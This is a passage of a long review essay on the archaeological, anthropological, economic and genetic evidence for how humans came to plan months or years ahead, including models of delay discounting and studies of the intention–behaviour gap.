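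The same question applies to the elephants that Neanderthals killed nearby. *Widespread evidence for elephant exploitation by Last Interglacial Neanderthals* estimates that a ten-tonne elephant would have provided more than 2,500 daily adult portions, enough to feed 100 people for 25 days. The researchers infer that Neanderthals gathered in large groups, stored the food, or both. But they might instead have left much of the meat to rot.

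Food storage often leaves no trace. Scott and Hosfield (2021) list shelter, clothing and meat left to ferment among the survival strategies that are invisible in the early record. According to Kindler and colleagues, all recorded foragers of middle and northern latitudes stored food and could not have survived without it. Neanderthals plausibly stored food too, though the hunters at Neumark-Nord hunted year-round, so they could get at least some fresh meat in winter.

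### Traps, poison and food stores

A snare can catch an animal while its maker is away. Wadley inferred that people at Sibudu used snares about 65,000 years ago, partly because they ate so many blue duikers, small forest antelopes that are hard to hunt with spears. No snares survive, and people might have used nets instead. If they used snares, they could have set them in the evening and checked them the next morning.

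In *Causal Reasoning and Event Cognition as Evolutionary Determinants of Language Structure*, Gärdenfors (2021) counts poisoned arrows as evidence of long-term planning because the poison acts over time, often out of the hunter's sight. Preparing the arrows requires an understanding of delayed effects, but recent hunters in southern Africa usually follow a poisoned antelope for hours or a few days, much less than a season.

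Clearer evidence of preparation for months ahead appears only in roughly the last 20,000 years. At settlements of mammoth-bone houses on the plains of eastern Europe, such as Mezhyrich in Ukraine, Olga Soffer interpreted large pits as winter meat stores, but some contain many bones that people may have kept as fuel or building material. The granaries at Dhra' in Jordan, about 11,300 years old, are stronger evidence of storage. Ian Kuijt and Bill Finlayson found that they had raised floors, which would have protected grain from damp and rodents. The people of Dhra' were probably cultivating wild cereals but did not yet have domesticated ones, so these stores date from the beginnings of farming.

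| Find | Approximate age in years | Shortest horizon that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Stones at Nyayanga | 3.04–2.58 million | About 3 hours |
| Hand-axes | From 1.8 million | Less than an hour |
| Marrow bones at Qesem | 420,000–200,000 | About 2 weeks, if people kept them on purpose |
| Glue for stone tools | From 200,000 | Hours |
| Shellfish at Pinnacle Point | 164,000 | Hours, or up to 2 weeks if people predicted the tides |
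| Bone grease at Neumark-Nord | 125,000 | Hours |
| Probable snares at Sibudu | 65,000 | Overnight |
| Pits at Mezhyrich | 18,000 | Months, if they held winter food |
| Granaries at Dhra' | 11,300 | Months |

The planning horizons do not grow steadily over time. The archaeological record cannot rule out that earlier people planned months ahead, but it contains little evidence that they *had* to.

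### Foragers who store food and foragers who do not

The anthropologist James Woodburn distinguished two kinds of forager economy. In an immediate-return economy, people eat food on the day they get it or within a few days, and use simple, easily replaced tools. In a delayed-return economy, people wait months or years for some of the benefits of their work. They may own boats, large nets, fish traps or stores of food, or hold long-term rights over whom their relatives marry.

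Woodburn based much of this on the Hadza of northern Tanzania. When he lived with them, they stored almost no food, and a hungry person could usually find berries or roots within a short walk. They moved camp every few weeks, so someone who had chosen a poor place could soon leave it.

People on the Northwest Coast of North America caught large numbers of salmon when the fish swam upriver to breed, and dried or smoked them for winter. They had to build and repair their traps, nets and drying racks before the fish arrived. A household that dried too few salmon in autumn might not find out until midwinter, when it was too late to catch more.

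Some foragers need months of preparation and others need very little. Binford found that foragers tend to rely more on stored food where the growing season is short. Human ancestors lived mostly in Africa for millions of years, and many of them probably never faced a long, cold winter, though dry seasons could still have been hard. Ancient foragers may have lived quite differently from the Hadza, who have farmers and herders as neighbours, but the Hadza at least show that modern humans can live without large stores.

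Even in a society that stores food, not everyone has to plan. A young man on the Northwest Coast could start and stop fishing when his relatives did. He knew from custom when to start, and everyone could see from the approaching salmon when to hurry. Only one experienced person had to judge how much food the household needed and who would do the work. *Mental travels and the cognitive basis of language* argues that the demands of cooperation and long-distance planning increased during the last two million years, and that language evolved partly because it let people share memories and plans. If so, a group could carry out a plan that most of its members had not made.

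The best evidence of individual foresight among foragers who don't store food may be *hxaro*, a system of gift exchange among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari that Polly Wiessner studied. A person gives a partner a gift, such as beads, and may wait months or years for one in return. Some partners live up to 200 kilometres away, and people can stay with them when food runs short at home. Each person has a different set of partners to remember and relationships to maintain, so they can't rely on just following the group. Still, people may keep up these relationships more out of affection and obligation than because they picture a future drought.

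### Moving camp and raising children

Seasonal moves most directly test the reply about where to live and hunt. The Ju/'hoansi traditionally spread out to temporary pools after the rains and returned to permanent waterholes in the dry season. A family could follow this pattern for a lifetime by leaving each pool as it dried up. Older people remembered which waterholes had lasted through earlier droughts, and others could go with them. Planning months ahead would help a family choose between two waterholes, but they could also wait to decide until their pool was nearly dry.

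Waiting for the need to become obvious could be fatal where people had to reach a winter camp with enough dried meat before snow blocked the route. Even there, people who inherited a custom of drying meat every August would not have to work out the danger for themselves. Individual planning matters most when the custom fails, for example when the herds do not arrive and the group has to find another way to get through the winter.

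Raising children takes much longer than any winter, but it does not require planning years ahead. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues found that children in several foraging societies ate more than they produced until their late teens. Parents therefore have to provide food for many years, but they can do so by responding to each day's hunger. Chimpanzee mothers also care for their young for years, and researchers have no evidence that they plan that far ahead.

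Births can also be widely spaced without planning. Ju/'hoansi women traditionally had children about four years apart, which suited mothers who had to carry small children long distances. Melvin Konner and Carol Worthman attributed the long gap largely to very frequent breastfeeding, which suppresses ovulation. Parents sometimes plan for a child's future, such as by arranging a marriage years ahead, but most of the daily work of raising a child depends on lasting attachment and help from relatives. Raising children is therefore better evidence for coherence over time than for planning.

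### When modern behaviour began

In the thread, the case for weak selection depended on dating behavioural modernity to about 50,000 years ago. Richard Klein has long argued that human behaviour changed late, around that time. He points to the spread of art, ornaments, bone tools and new stone tools, and to the expansion of modern humans out of Africa. He suggests that a genetic change affecting the brain made these developments possible. Earlier examples exist, but he considers them too rare or doubtful to show that people already had the full modern ability.

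Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks answered in 2000 that the apparent revolution came from looking mainly at Europe, where modern humans arrived late. They found that the same kinds of behaviour had appeared in Africa at different times over more than 200,000 years. Later finds have strengthened their case. About 300,000 years ago, people at Olorgesailie in Kenya used pigments and obtained obsidian from at least 25 kilometres away. People at Bizmoune Cave in Morocco wore shell beads by about 142,000 years ago.

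In a 2023 review of the African evidence, Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will described a patchy record in which innovations appeared in different regions at different times and did not persist together as a set. They again rejected the idea of a single revolution. One genetic change is difficult to reconcile with this pattern, because the gene would presumably have remained when people stopped making beads. Changes in population size and in contact between groups explain the pattern better, because a small, isolated group can lose a skill when the few people who know it die.

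In a 2024 study, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools spanning 3.3 million years. The number of steps rose markedly after about 600,000 years ago, which they interpret as a sign that people were building on knowledge from earlier generations. If they are right, people were learning long procedures from one another well before the supposed revolution, although each procedure may still have taken only hours.

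A lack of art or ornaments is also weak evidence of a simple mind. Steven Mithen noted that the objects Neanderthals left suggest a simple and uniform social life, while their fossils and environments suggest a complex and varied one. He attributed the mismatch to how the mind evolved, but differences in what people taught their children could produce a similar mismatch.

The gradual account fits the African evidence better than Klein's late date, though the late date still has defenders. The commenter therefore had little basis for choosing 50,000 years ago as the starting point, whether or not that left enough time for selection to have much effect. The date of beads and paintings is also a poor guide to planning, because a person can make a bead in an afternoon, and people who left no beads may still have dried meat for the winter.

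## Whether natural selection could have favoured long-range planning

Planning months ahead would have helped people who had to dry enough fish in autumn to last until spring, but that doesn't prove natural selection favoured it. Arithmetic is also useful, yet nobody thinks it spread because ancestral humans who were good at it raised more children.

To show that selection favoured planning, researchers would need evidence of heritable differences in planning that affected how many children people raised. Biologists have much of the comparable evidence for spatial memory in mountain chickadees. Researchers cannot test how well people planned 50,000 years ago, so research on humans relies on mathematical models, living people and DNA.

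The energy an ability uses also provides some evidence about whether selection favoured it. Fish that live in dark caves tend to lose their eyes over many generations, partly because eyes use energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so it must have brought benefits that outweighed this use. But those benefits might have come from memory, speech or social life rather than planning. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that species with relatively large brains may have a head start in evolving the ability to plan. If so, planning might have required little extra energy in human ancestors, and a small benefit would have been enough for selection to favour it.

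Most of the mathematical and genetic work is about patience, which is only part of long-range planning. Someone who cares little about next winter has little reason to plan for it, and someone whose patience runs out will drop a plan halfway. But a patient person can still be bad at working out what to do.

### Delay discounting and changes of mind

Delay discounting means valuing a reward less the later it arrives. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. The choices of people, pigeons, rats and monkeys roughly fit a hyperbolic curve:

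V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the present value of the reward, A is its amount and D is the delay. The number k determines how steeply value falls with delay. The table shows the present values of 100 and 150 units of money if k is 0.1 per day.

| Days until the 100 | Days until the 150 | Present value of the 100 | Present value of the 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
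| 0 | 10 | 100 | 75 |

The rows also show how one person's choice changes as time passes. If she decides today to wait for the 150, in 20 days she will have no preference between the two amounts, and in 30 days she will take the 100. Economists call this a preference reversal. It is a small failure of coherence over time, because she undoes her earlier decision although only the date has changed.

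In *Hyperbolic discounting*, Chris Said (2018) describes an example from the psychologist George Ainslie. Many people would choose $50 now over $100 in six months, but not $50 in three months over $100 in nine months.

Someone who discounts exponentially never changes her mind in this way. The formula is V = A × e^(−rD), where r is a constant rate, so each extra day removes the same proportion of the remaining value. Ten extra days reduce the value of the 150 by the same proportion whether they begin now or in a month. Exponential discounting therefore looks like the rational standard, and hyperbolic discounting like a defect that selection failed to remove.

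### When impatience makes sense

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that the hyperbolic curve can be a sensible response to the risk that a future reward will disappear before an animal can collect it. If the risk per day is a known constant λ, called the hazard rate, the chance that the reward is still there after D days is e^(−λD). An animal that values rewards by this chance should discount them exponentially.

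Usually, though, the animal does not know λ. Suppose that low hazards are more common than high ones and follow an exponential distribution with average k, so that the probability density of λ is (1/k) × e^(−λ/k). To find the overall chance that the reward survives, one averages over all possible hazards:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λD) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + D) = 1 / (1 + kD)

This is exactly the hyperbolic curve. Each possible hazard rate gives an exponential discount curve, but the average of those curves is not exponential, because the high-risk rewards disappear early. A reward that has lasted 30 days was probably fairly safe all along, so another ten days of waiting add little risk.

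Dasgupta and Maskin objected in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's model does not explain why people change their minds. If k is again 0.1 a day and both rewards are still available after 30 days, the person has learnt that the hazard is probably low, and her estimate of it falls from 10 to 2.5 per cent a day. The chance that the larger reward lasts another ten days is now 80 per cent, so it is worth 120, and she should keep waiting. The model therefore explains why people are more patient about distant choices than immediate ones, but it predicts that they will become more patient as the date approaches, whereas in fact they often switch to the smaller reward.

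Dasgupta and Maskin's model produces preference reversals. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries contain more food but are expected to ripen later. Either crop might ripen early, and the bird would gain more if the blackberries did, so it starts by watching them. Each day without early ripening makes it less likely, which reduces the value of watching the blackberries more than the value of watching the raspberries. At some point the bird does better by switching to the raspberries.

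On this account, animals evolved urges that work well when they don't know exactly when food will come. The same urges lead to poor choices when the timing is fixed, as in an experiment or a savings plan. Pigeons can learn to commit themselves in advance to the larger, later reward, and people put money into accounts they cannot touch until Christmas.

Neither model shows that human ancestors usually faced the risks it assumes. But both weaken the argument, made in the discussion under Ngo's post, that human failures to finish long projects are a sign that coherence was hard to evolve despite strong selection for it. If dropping a plan was often the better choice, selection may have produced roughly as much persistence as was useful.

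### How patient selection should have made people

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers tried to calculate the rate at which humans should have evolved to discount the future. He considered a mother who can use some resources now or save them for her daughter, who will receive them one generation later, when she is as old as her mother is now.

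At the same age, the two women have the same prospects of having more children, so the resources help each of them equally. But a daughter has only a one-half chance of carrying a particular rare gene of her mother's. A gene that makes mothers save will therefore break even only if saving doubles the benefit. If the benefit grows at an annual rate i for a generation of T years, then:

e^(iT) = 2, so i = ln 2 / T

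Rogers used a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, which gives a rate of 0.693 / 28.9 = 0.024, or 2.4 per cent a year. In a growing population one would add the growth rate, but he assumed that growth averaged about zero in prehistory. He thought the result agreed reasonably well with long-term interest rates.

For shorter delays, the rate in his model depends on age. A 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit five years away by 5.9 per cent a year, but one 20 years away by an average of only 3.2 per cent. These rates do not cause preference reversals, because the rate for a given future year is nearly the same whenever she makes the decision. Rogers also predicted that children would discount slowly and young adults very fast, but in experiments by Leonard Green and colleagues, children discounted more steeply than young adults. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences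 and Intergenerational Transfers* uses another model and concludes that discount rates are probably U-shaped across age, which fits the children's results better.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accepted Rogers's general approach but argued that the 2 per cent rate does not follow from it. A mother who has a daughter at 20 waits 20 years for the daughter to reach the mother's present age, and a mother who has one at 30 waits 30. For saved resources to double in that time, the first mother needs a rate of 3.5 per cent and the second a rate of 2.3 per cent, so no single rate can make both indifferent between spending and saving. At 2.4 per cent, resources saved for 20 years grow by a factor of only 1.6, so the younger mother should save nothing for her daughter to use at that age.

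They also found that Rogers mistakenly treated all children of the same age as having equal prospects, although a child whose mother has saved for her is more likely to survive and reproduce. In their example, correcting this leads to more saving. Rogers also did not account for the possibility that the daughter dies before she receives anything. These objections are convincing, so the close match between 2.4 per cent and real interest rates is not evidence that selection set human patience.

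Measured discount rates are often much higher than the simplest evolutionary model predicts. In that model, people discount at the death rate plus the rate of population growth. Annual mortality among recent foragers ranges from about 1 per cent at age ten to 4 per cent at age sixty, and human populations hardly grew over most of prehistory, so the model predicts discount rates of only about 1 to 4 per cent a year. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) cites estimates of 12 to 20 per cent, at which a reward loses half its value in roughly four to six years.

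Robson and Samuelson suggest that disasters that strike everyone at once explain part of the gap. Suppose a population grows by 3 per cent a year in normal times, but occasional droughts keep its long-run growth near zero. A woman who puts off having children falls behind the others by 3 per cent a year, and a drought that kills the same proportion of every family does not help her catch up. If her own risk of dying is 2 per cent a year, she should discount the future at about 5 per cent a year. This narrows the gap, but few human populations have grown faster than 4 per cent a year, so the simple form of this explanation cannot account for discount rates of 12 per cent or more.

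Salali and Migliano (2015), in *Future Discounting in Congo Basin Hunter-Gatherers Declines with Socio-Economic Transitions*, found that Mbendjele BaYaka foragers in northern Congo discount the future more than nearby farmers do. They argue that where people store no food and must share what they get, valuing the present helps to prevent anyone from accumulating wealth and so protects the sharing they all depend on. On this view, saving becomes worthwhile once people can store food and keep it. A low discount rate such as Rogers's would then be a poor guide to what selection favoured in such immediate-return economies.

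### Inherited differences in patience

Natural selection can change how patient people are only if differences in patience are partly heritable. Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025) report in *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* that twin studies attribute 35 to 62 per cent of the variation in delay discounting to genetic differences. These estimates come from comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people.

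Thorpe and colleagues gave 134,935 American customers of 23andMe a questionnaire with 27 choices between money now and more money later, then looked for genetic variants associated with the answers. They found associations at eleven places in the genome. Common variants together accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in answers, less than in the twin studies, partly because this method misses rare variants. An association from an earlier study of 23,217 people did not replicate. Deng, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children*, estimated a heritability of 20 per cent among 5,548 children aged nine and ten, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

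Patience therefore seems to be partly heritable, at least in the populations studied. These figures may not apply to ancient foragers, because heritability depends on the environment as well as on genes. For example, if some families can trust that promised money will arrive and others cannot, differences in upbringing will account for more of the variation in patience.

The evidence on reproduction is weaker. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* (Fieder and Huber, 2026) studied 5,693 people born around 1940, most of whom finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. It used a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, to predict how steeply each person discounts delayed rewards. People whose scores predicted steeper discounting had their first child earlier. They also had slightly more children, but the difference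 was not statistically significant in either sex.

If this slight difference is real, selection in this group favoured impatience. This is weak evidence about foragers, because these people had access to contraception and to long schooling, which often delays parenthood. The score was also based on the earlier, smaller genetic study, and nobody had measured the participants' own discounting.

### Whether 50,000 years was too short

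The breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict the results of selection, gives a rough check on the claim in Ngo's thread that 50,000 years was too short:

R = h² × S

R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next, and h² is the trait's heritability. S is the selection differential, the amount by which parents exceed the average of their whole generation, with each parent weighted by the number of children they raise. If people one standard deviation better at planning than average raise 1 per cent more children, S is 0.01 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.3, average planning ability then rises by 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 standard deviations a generation.

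At 28 years per generation, 50,000 years is about 1,800 generations, enough for planning ability to rise by 5.4 standard deviations. If it rose by just five, the average person at the end would plan better than all but about one in 3.5 million people at the start. With a heritability of only 0.1, the rise would still be 1.8 standard deviations. In principle, even selection too weak to notice in a lifetime could therefore have improved planning substantially over 50,000 years.

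The calculation assumes that heritability stays constant, although selection can use up genetic variation faster than mutation replaces it. It also assumes that better planning has no harmful side effects, such as a larger brain that makes birth more dangerous. Above all, it assumes that selection favoured planning in every generation. If selection favoured planning in 55 per cent of generations and worked against it equally strongly in the rest, the total change would be only about half a standard deviation. Such reversals are plausible, since people who save for the future do well in stable times but may lose everything in a war or an epidemic.

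Ancient DNA provides some evidence on how steady selection has been. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 modern people. It looked for genetic variants that became steadily more or less common over the last 10,000 years, beyond what migration and chance would explain, and found strong evidence of such selection at 479 places in the genome.

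Some of the changes reversed direction. One variant, which greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies, rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers also point out that if selection this widespread had kept the same direction for tens of thousands of years, populations in different parts of the world should differ completely at many places in the genome. They differ completely at only a handful, so the pressures have probably changed over time. This gives good reason to doubt that planning improved by anything like five standard deviations.

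Akbari and colleagues also found changes in groups of variants that predict behaviour today. Over 10,000 years, the average polygenic score rose by 0.74 standard deviations for intelligence test results, 0.63 for years of schooling and 1.12 for household income. Most of the increase happened more than 2,000 years ago. For schooling, they found the same trend when they based the score on a study of East Asians, which makes it unlikely that unnoticed migration within western Eurasia explains the result.

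This shows that selection can shift many variants related to behaviour within a few hundred generations, but not that people became better planners. There were no schools at the time, so selection could not have acted on years of schooling itself. Many of the same variants are associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection might have acted on metabolism and affected behaviour only as a side effect. Thorpe and colleagues found that the genes linked to patience overlap considerably with those linked to longer schooling, so patience may have increased too, but that is an inference from modern associations. In Iceland, selection over the last century lowered the genetic score for schooling.

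It is also unclear how far the results apply outside western Eurasia. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, note that most such studies have been limited to Europe, and they tested 7,244 people from five regions of the world, finding 31 clear signals of selection. In addition, most human evolution took place in Africa long before the last 10,000 years.

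### Planning as a by-product

Planning could also have improved without being selected for, perhaps as a by-product of selection for general intelligence. Thorpe and colleagues found that steep discounting had a genetic correlation of −0.39 with intelligence and −0.57 with years of schooling. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genetic variants affect two traits, on a scale from −1 to 1. If selection favoured intelligence because it helped people track animals or win allies, patience might have increased too.

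Patience probably reflects more than general intelligence. When the researchers statistically removed the genetic effects related to intelligence, schooling and executive function (the ability to control one's attention and actions), many of the links between discounting and health remained. This result does not show what selection acted on, because a trait can have partly separate genes and still have no effect on reproduction.

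Better memory might also have brought better foresight. Tulving's patient K.C. lost the ability to remember events from his own life after a brain injury, and he could not imagine what he might do the next day either. This suggests that people build imagined futures partly out of remembered events. Suddendorf and Corballis have argued for the opposite order, that memory for events evolved because it helps people prepare for the future. K.C.'s case doesn't show which evolved first. Although K.C. could not imagine his future, he discounted later money much as other people do when Donna Kwan and colleagues offered him choices between money now and money later. Studies of discounting may therefore reveal little about the ability to imagine future events.

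Language also helps people form and share long-range plans, but it has so many everyday uses that selection could have favoured it even if nobody had ever planned beyond the next day.

Van Schaik and colleagues also raise the possibility that planning in great apes is just a by-product of other abilities. This is partly why they looked for planning in the wild. If apes planned only in experiments, natural selection probably would not have favoured planning itself. Evidence that apes plan in the wild makes selection more plausible, but it doesn't rule out a by-product, because by-products can be useful too.

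### Planning as a learnt skill

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that children learn several distinctively human ways of thinking from other people, much as they learn to read. Her main examples include imitation and understanding what others think. On her account, genes contribute simpler things, such as an interest in faces and voices and a powerful general ability to learn. Children could learn to plan in the same way if adults keep asking them what they will need tomorrow and what they will do if it rains.

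In a 2016 study, Oded Galor and Ömer Özak found that people whose ancestors lived where crops yielded more calories tend to be more oriented towards the long term today. They argue that good harvests rewarded people for planting and waiting, which made later generations more patient through learning and selection. The link also appears among the children of immigrants, who no longer live where their ancestors farmed, so families seem to pass on this patience.

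Families pass on both genes and habits, but learning is the more likely explanation for one part of Galor and Özak's result, the effect of the new crops that crossed the Atlantic after 1492. Only about 17 generations have passed since then. At the rate in the breeder's-equation example, genetic change over that time would be about 0.05 standard deviations, and selection would have to be many times stronger to produce a noticeable effect.

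The BaYaka may have changed even faster. *Social ties in the Congo Basin*, a review of how foragers and farmers there live together, reports that those who stay near market towns are more oriented towards the future and more unequal in wealth. Genes could not have changed much in so short a time. But more patient families might have chosen to stay near the towns, so the link does not prove that town life made anyone more patient.

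Rogers anticipated the objection that people learn patience from their culture. One reply is that selection also shaped the human capacity for culture, so people tend to learn whatever selection would have favoured anyway. Rogers did not think this was entirely right, but he argued that a model without culture might still predict behaviour fairly well. His argument is less convincing for plans that last months, because customs can spread and disappear much faster than genes.

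People may also behave as if they were planning because others reward them for it. A girl who helps to hang fish on drying racks in August benefits from the food in January. She could hardly learn to help from the food alone, because she does thousands of other things in between. But her mother praises her the same evening, which is soon enough for ordinary learning. Groups whose customs happened to secure enough winter food would survive more often, and others would copy them. Over time, people could acquire many habits that serve distant goals without anyone having worked out why. A teenager may likewise apply to university mainly because her friends are applying and her parents approve.

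This account explains how people follow existing plans better than it explains how they make new ones. Roald Amundsen learnt from the Netsilik Inuit how to drive dogs and dress for extreme cold. In early 1911 he used these skills to lay food depots in Antarctica for a journey to the South Pole that began that October. Social reward could explain much of his skill, and perhaps why he wanted to reach the Pole. But nobody had made that journey before, so he could not have learnt the plan for it from anyone else's success.

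## How well humans carry out long plans

In 1909, Amundsen was raising money for an expedition to the North Pole when he heard that two other explorers claimed to have reached it. He switched to the South Pole and kept to that goal for more than two years. Both sides in Ngo's thread assumed that humans are generally bad at keeping to long plans. To test this, we have to distinguish a failure to carry out a plan from a sensible change of mind.

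### Intention as commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention as a commitment that settles a question about the future. Suppose a man decides in March to spend September walking across Wales. His plan is partial, because he has not chosen a route or booked anywhere to sleep, but it already affects his other decisions. In *Rational planning agency*, Bratman writes that plans pose problems about means, filter the possible solutions and guide action. The walker now has to find a tent, and he turns down a job that starts on 10 September.

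Bratman thinks three norms govern plans. Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* illustrates them with a woman who has a toothache. Consistency requires her not to book the dentist for when she has to be elsewhere. Means-end coherence requires her to arrange a way to get there, such as a taxi. Stability gives her a reason not to skip the appointment once she has ordered the taxi. Coherence over time, as defined here, is closest to Bratman's stability.

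Agents should be reluctant to reconsider their plans, partly because thinking takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed a design for an artificial agent with limited resources, in which plans reduce how much further reasoning the agent has to do. An agent that reopened every decision each morning would get little done, but abandoning a plan is sometimes the right choice. A study that measures only how many people did what they had intended will therefore count some good decisions as failures.

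### What commitment would look like in an animal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, defined an agent's commitment to a goal by when the agent can drop it. In a strict version, the agent gives up only when it believes it has succeeded or cannot succeed.

This suggests a test for an ape that has set out for one of two distant feeding sites. On the way, the experimenter shows it a slightly better option, which it would have chosen at the start. A committed ape should usually keep going. If it learns that its chosen site is empty, it should give up, whereas an ape following a habitual route might continue. If a fallen tree blocks the path, the committed ape should look for another way to the same site.

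Brian Sweis, David Redish and colleagues studied something close to the first part of this test in mice, rats and humans in 2018. The rodents ran between feeders, where a tone indicated how long they had to wait for food. They could refuse at the entrance, or start waiting and leave early. The longer they had already waited, the more likely they were to stay, even when the remaining wait was the same. Time spent hesitating at the entrance did not make them more likely to stay.

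Torben Ott and colleagues later offered a simpler explanation. If an animal is more patient on some trials than on others, it will leave early when it is impatient. The remaining trials will mostly be ones where it was patient all along, so it will seem to have become more committed while waiting. Sozou similarly pointed out that rewards that have lasted a long time were probably safe from the start. The waits were also no longer than about half a minute.

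Van Schaik's orangutans might have been committed in this sense, since they returned to the direction of their evening calls after detours, but no one tested whether they would refuse a better destination.

### How far ahead people think in daily life

Rummel, Snijder and Kvavilashvili (2022), in *Prospective memories in the wild*, sent 250 people (median age 23) six messages a day for five days, asking what they had just been thinking about. On average, 32 per cent of their thoughts were about the future and 6 per cent were about the past. The last column of the table gives a rough figure for all thoughts, found by multiplying the shares.

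| Period the thought was about | Share of future thoughts | Approximate share of all thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Next 24 hours | 59% | 19% |
| Next 3 days | 8% | 3% |
| Next week | 10% | 3% |
| Next months | 18% | 6% |
| Next year and beyond | 5% | 2% |

Other methods also find that people think mostly about the near future. *Penumbral thoughts*, a study of what people think about when they wake up, reports an average rating of 2.16 for thoughts about the day ahead, 1.30 for the week ahead and 0.56 for the year ahead. *Frequency, characteristics and functions of future-oriented thoughts in daily life* (D'Argembeau, Renaud and Van der Linden, 2011) found that thoughts about the near future were more specific than those about the far future and more often helped people plan what to do. Its participants noted an average of 59 thoughts about the future on a typical day, according to *Conversational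 Time Travel*, but the sample was very small.

People can pursue distant goals without often thinking about them, so Rummel's survey doesn't show that they rarely pursue such goals. On Bratman's account, once people have settled on a plan, they don't have to keep thinking about it. A medical student worrying about tomorrow's anatomy test may be working towards a career that starts in five years, but in the survey her thought would count as one about the next 24 hours.

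### How many moves ahead people plan

Researchers can use games to estimate how many steps people look ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a two-player game in which players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. They fitted a computer model to each player's choices. The model scores positions by the patterns of pieces on the board, searches ahead from the most promising moves and discards moves that look bad. It also overlooks some patterns at random, so it makes human-like mistakes. The researchers defined planning depth as the length of the best sequence of moves the model had found, counting both players' moves.

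Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. They found the same trend in 1,000 mobile app players, whose planning depth rose by a little under one move over 100 games.

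Most estimates were between four and six moves, but players probably planned only the first few in detail. A version of the model that stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change gives lower estimates. Players planned more deeply with 20 seconds per move than with five, but they played no better. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

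Researchers still disagree about how much of expertise comes from looking further ahead, according to *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023), a commentary on the study. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes the long dispute about chess. In 1946, Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players, but the stronger ones remembered positions better. Some later experiments found that experts searched deeper. The review also describes evidence that people split problems into subtasks, and a model in which they look ahead to a certain point and judge the rest by habit.

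Kuperwajs and colleagues regard it as an open question whether such findings apply outside the laboratory. Even if they do, people who can plan only about six steps ahead can still plan for years by using large steps, as foragers do when they choose seasonal camps. The limit matters more for work such as writing a large program, where many small steps affect one another.

### Whether people do what they intend

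*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a summary of 422 studies in which people's intentions correlated with their later behaviour at 0.53 on average. Intentions therefore account statistically for about 28 per cent (0.53 squared) of the differences in what people do. But habit may explain part of this link, because someone who already runs every week will both intend to run and do it.

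Experiments that change people's intentions are therefore more informative. In these experiments, a medium-to-large change in intention changed behaviour by only 0.36 standard deviations. If behaviour is normally distributed, the average person whose intention was strengthened did more of the intended behaviour than about 64 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

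Most of the gap comes from people who intend to change their behaviour but do not. In an earlier review, Sheeran found that 47 per cent of people with an intention failed to act on it. Some forget. In one experiment, 8 per cent of young, healthy participants failed to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24 per cent failed when their attention was divided. Others miss an opportunity or have second thoughts when the time comes.

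People are most likely to act on intentions that stay the same over time. Sheeran and Webb also describe a study in which people who saw themselves as exercisers were better at acting on their intentions to exercise. This gives some support to the idea that a stable self-schema helps people keep to modern plans, although people may also come to see themselves as exercisers because they keep exercising.

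These results show that follow-through is often poor, but much of the research is about health, where Jekauc et al. (2025) still describe the gap between intention and behaviour as a persistent challenge. Someone who intends to eat less sugar has to resist an old habit many times a day and sees little benefit at first. The work may be easier to return to when the goal is to finish a project, such as building a boat.

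### Late theses and expensive railways

People also tend to underestimate how long their plans will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their undergraduate theses. The students predicted an average of 34 days but took 56. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49 days. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had thought most likely.

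People who underestimate how long a task will take can still pursue it coherently. A student who works steadily on her thesis for 56 days has kept to her goal, even if she expected to finish three weeks earlier. Optimism may even help. Sheeran and Webb cite research in which people put more effort into optimistic goals than into realistic ones and performed better as a result.

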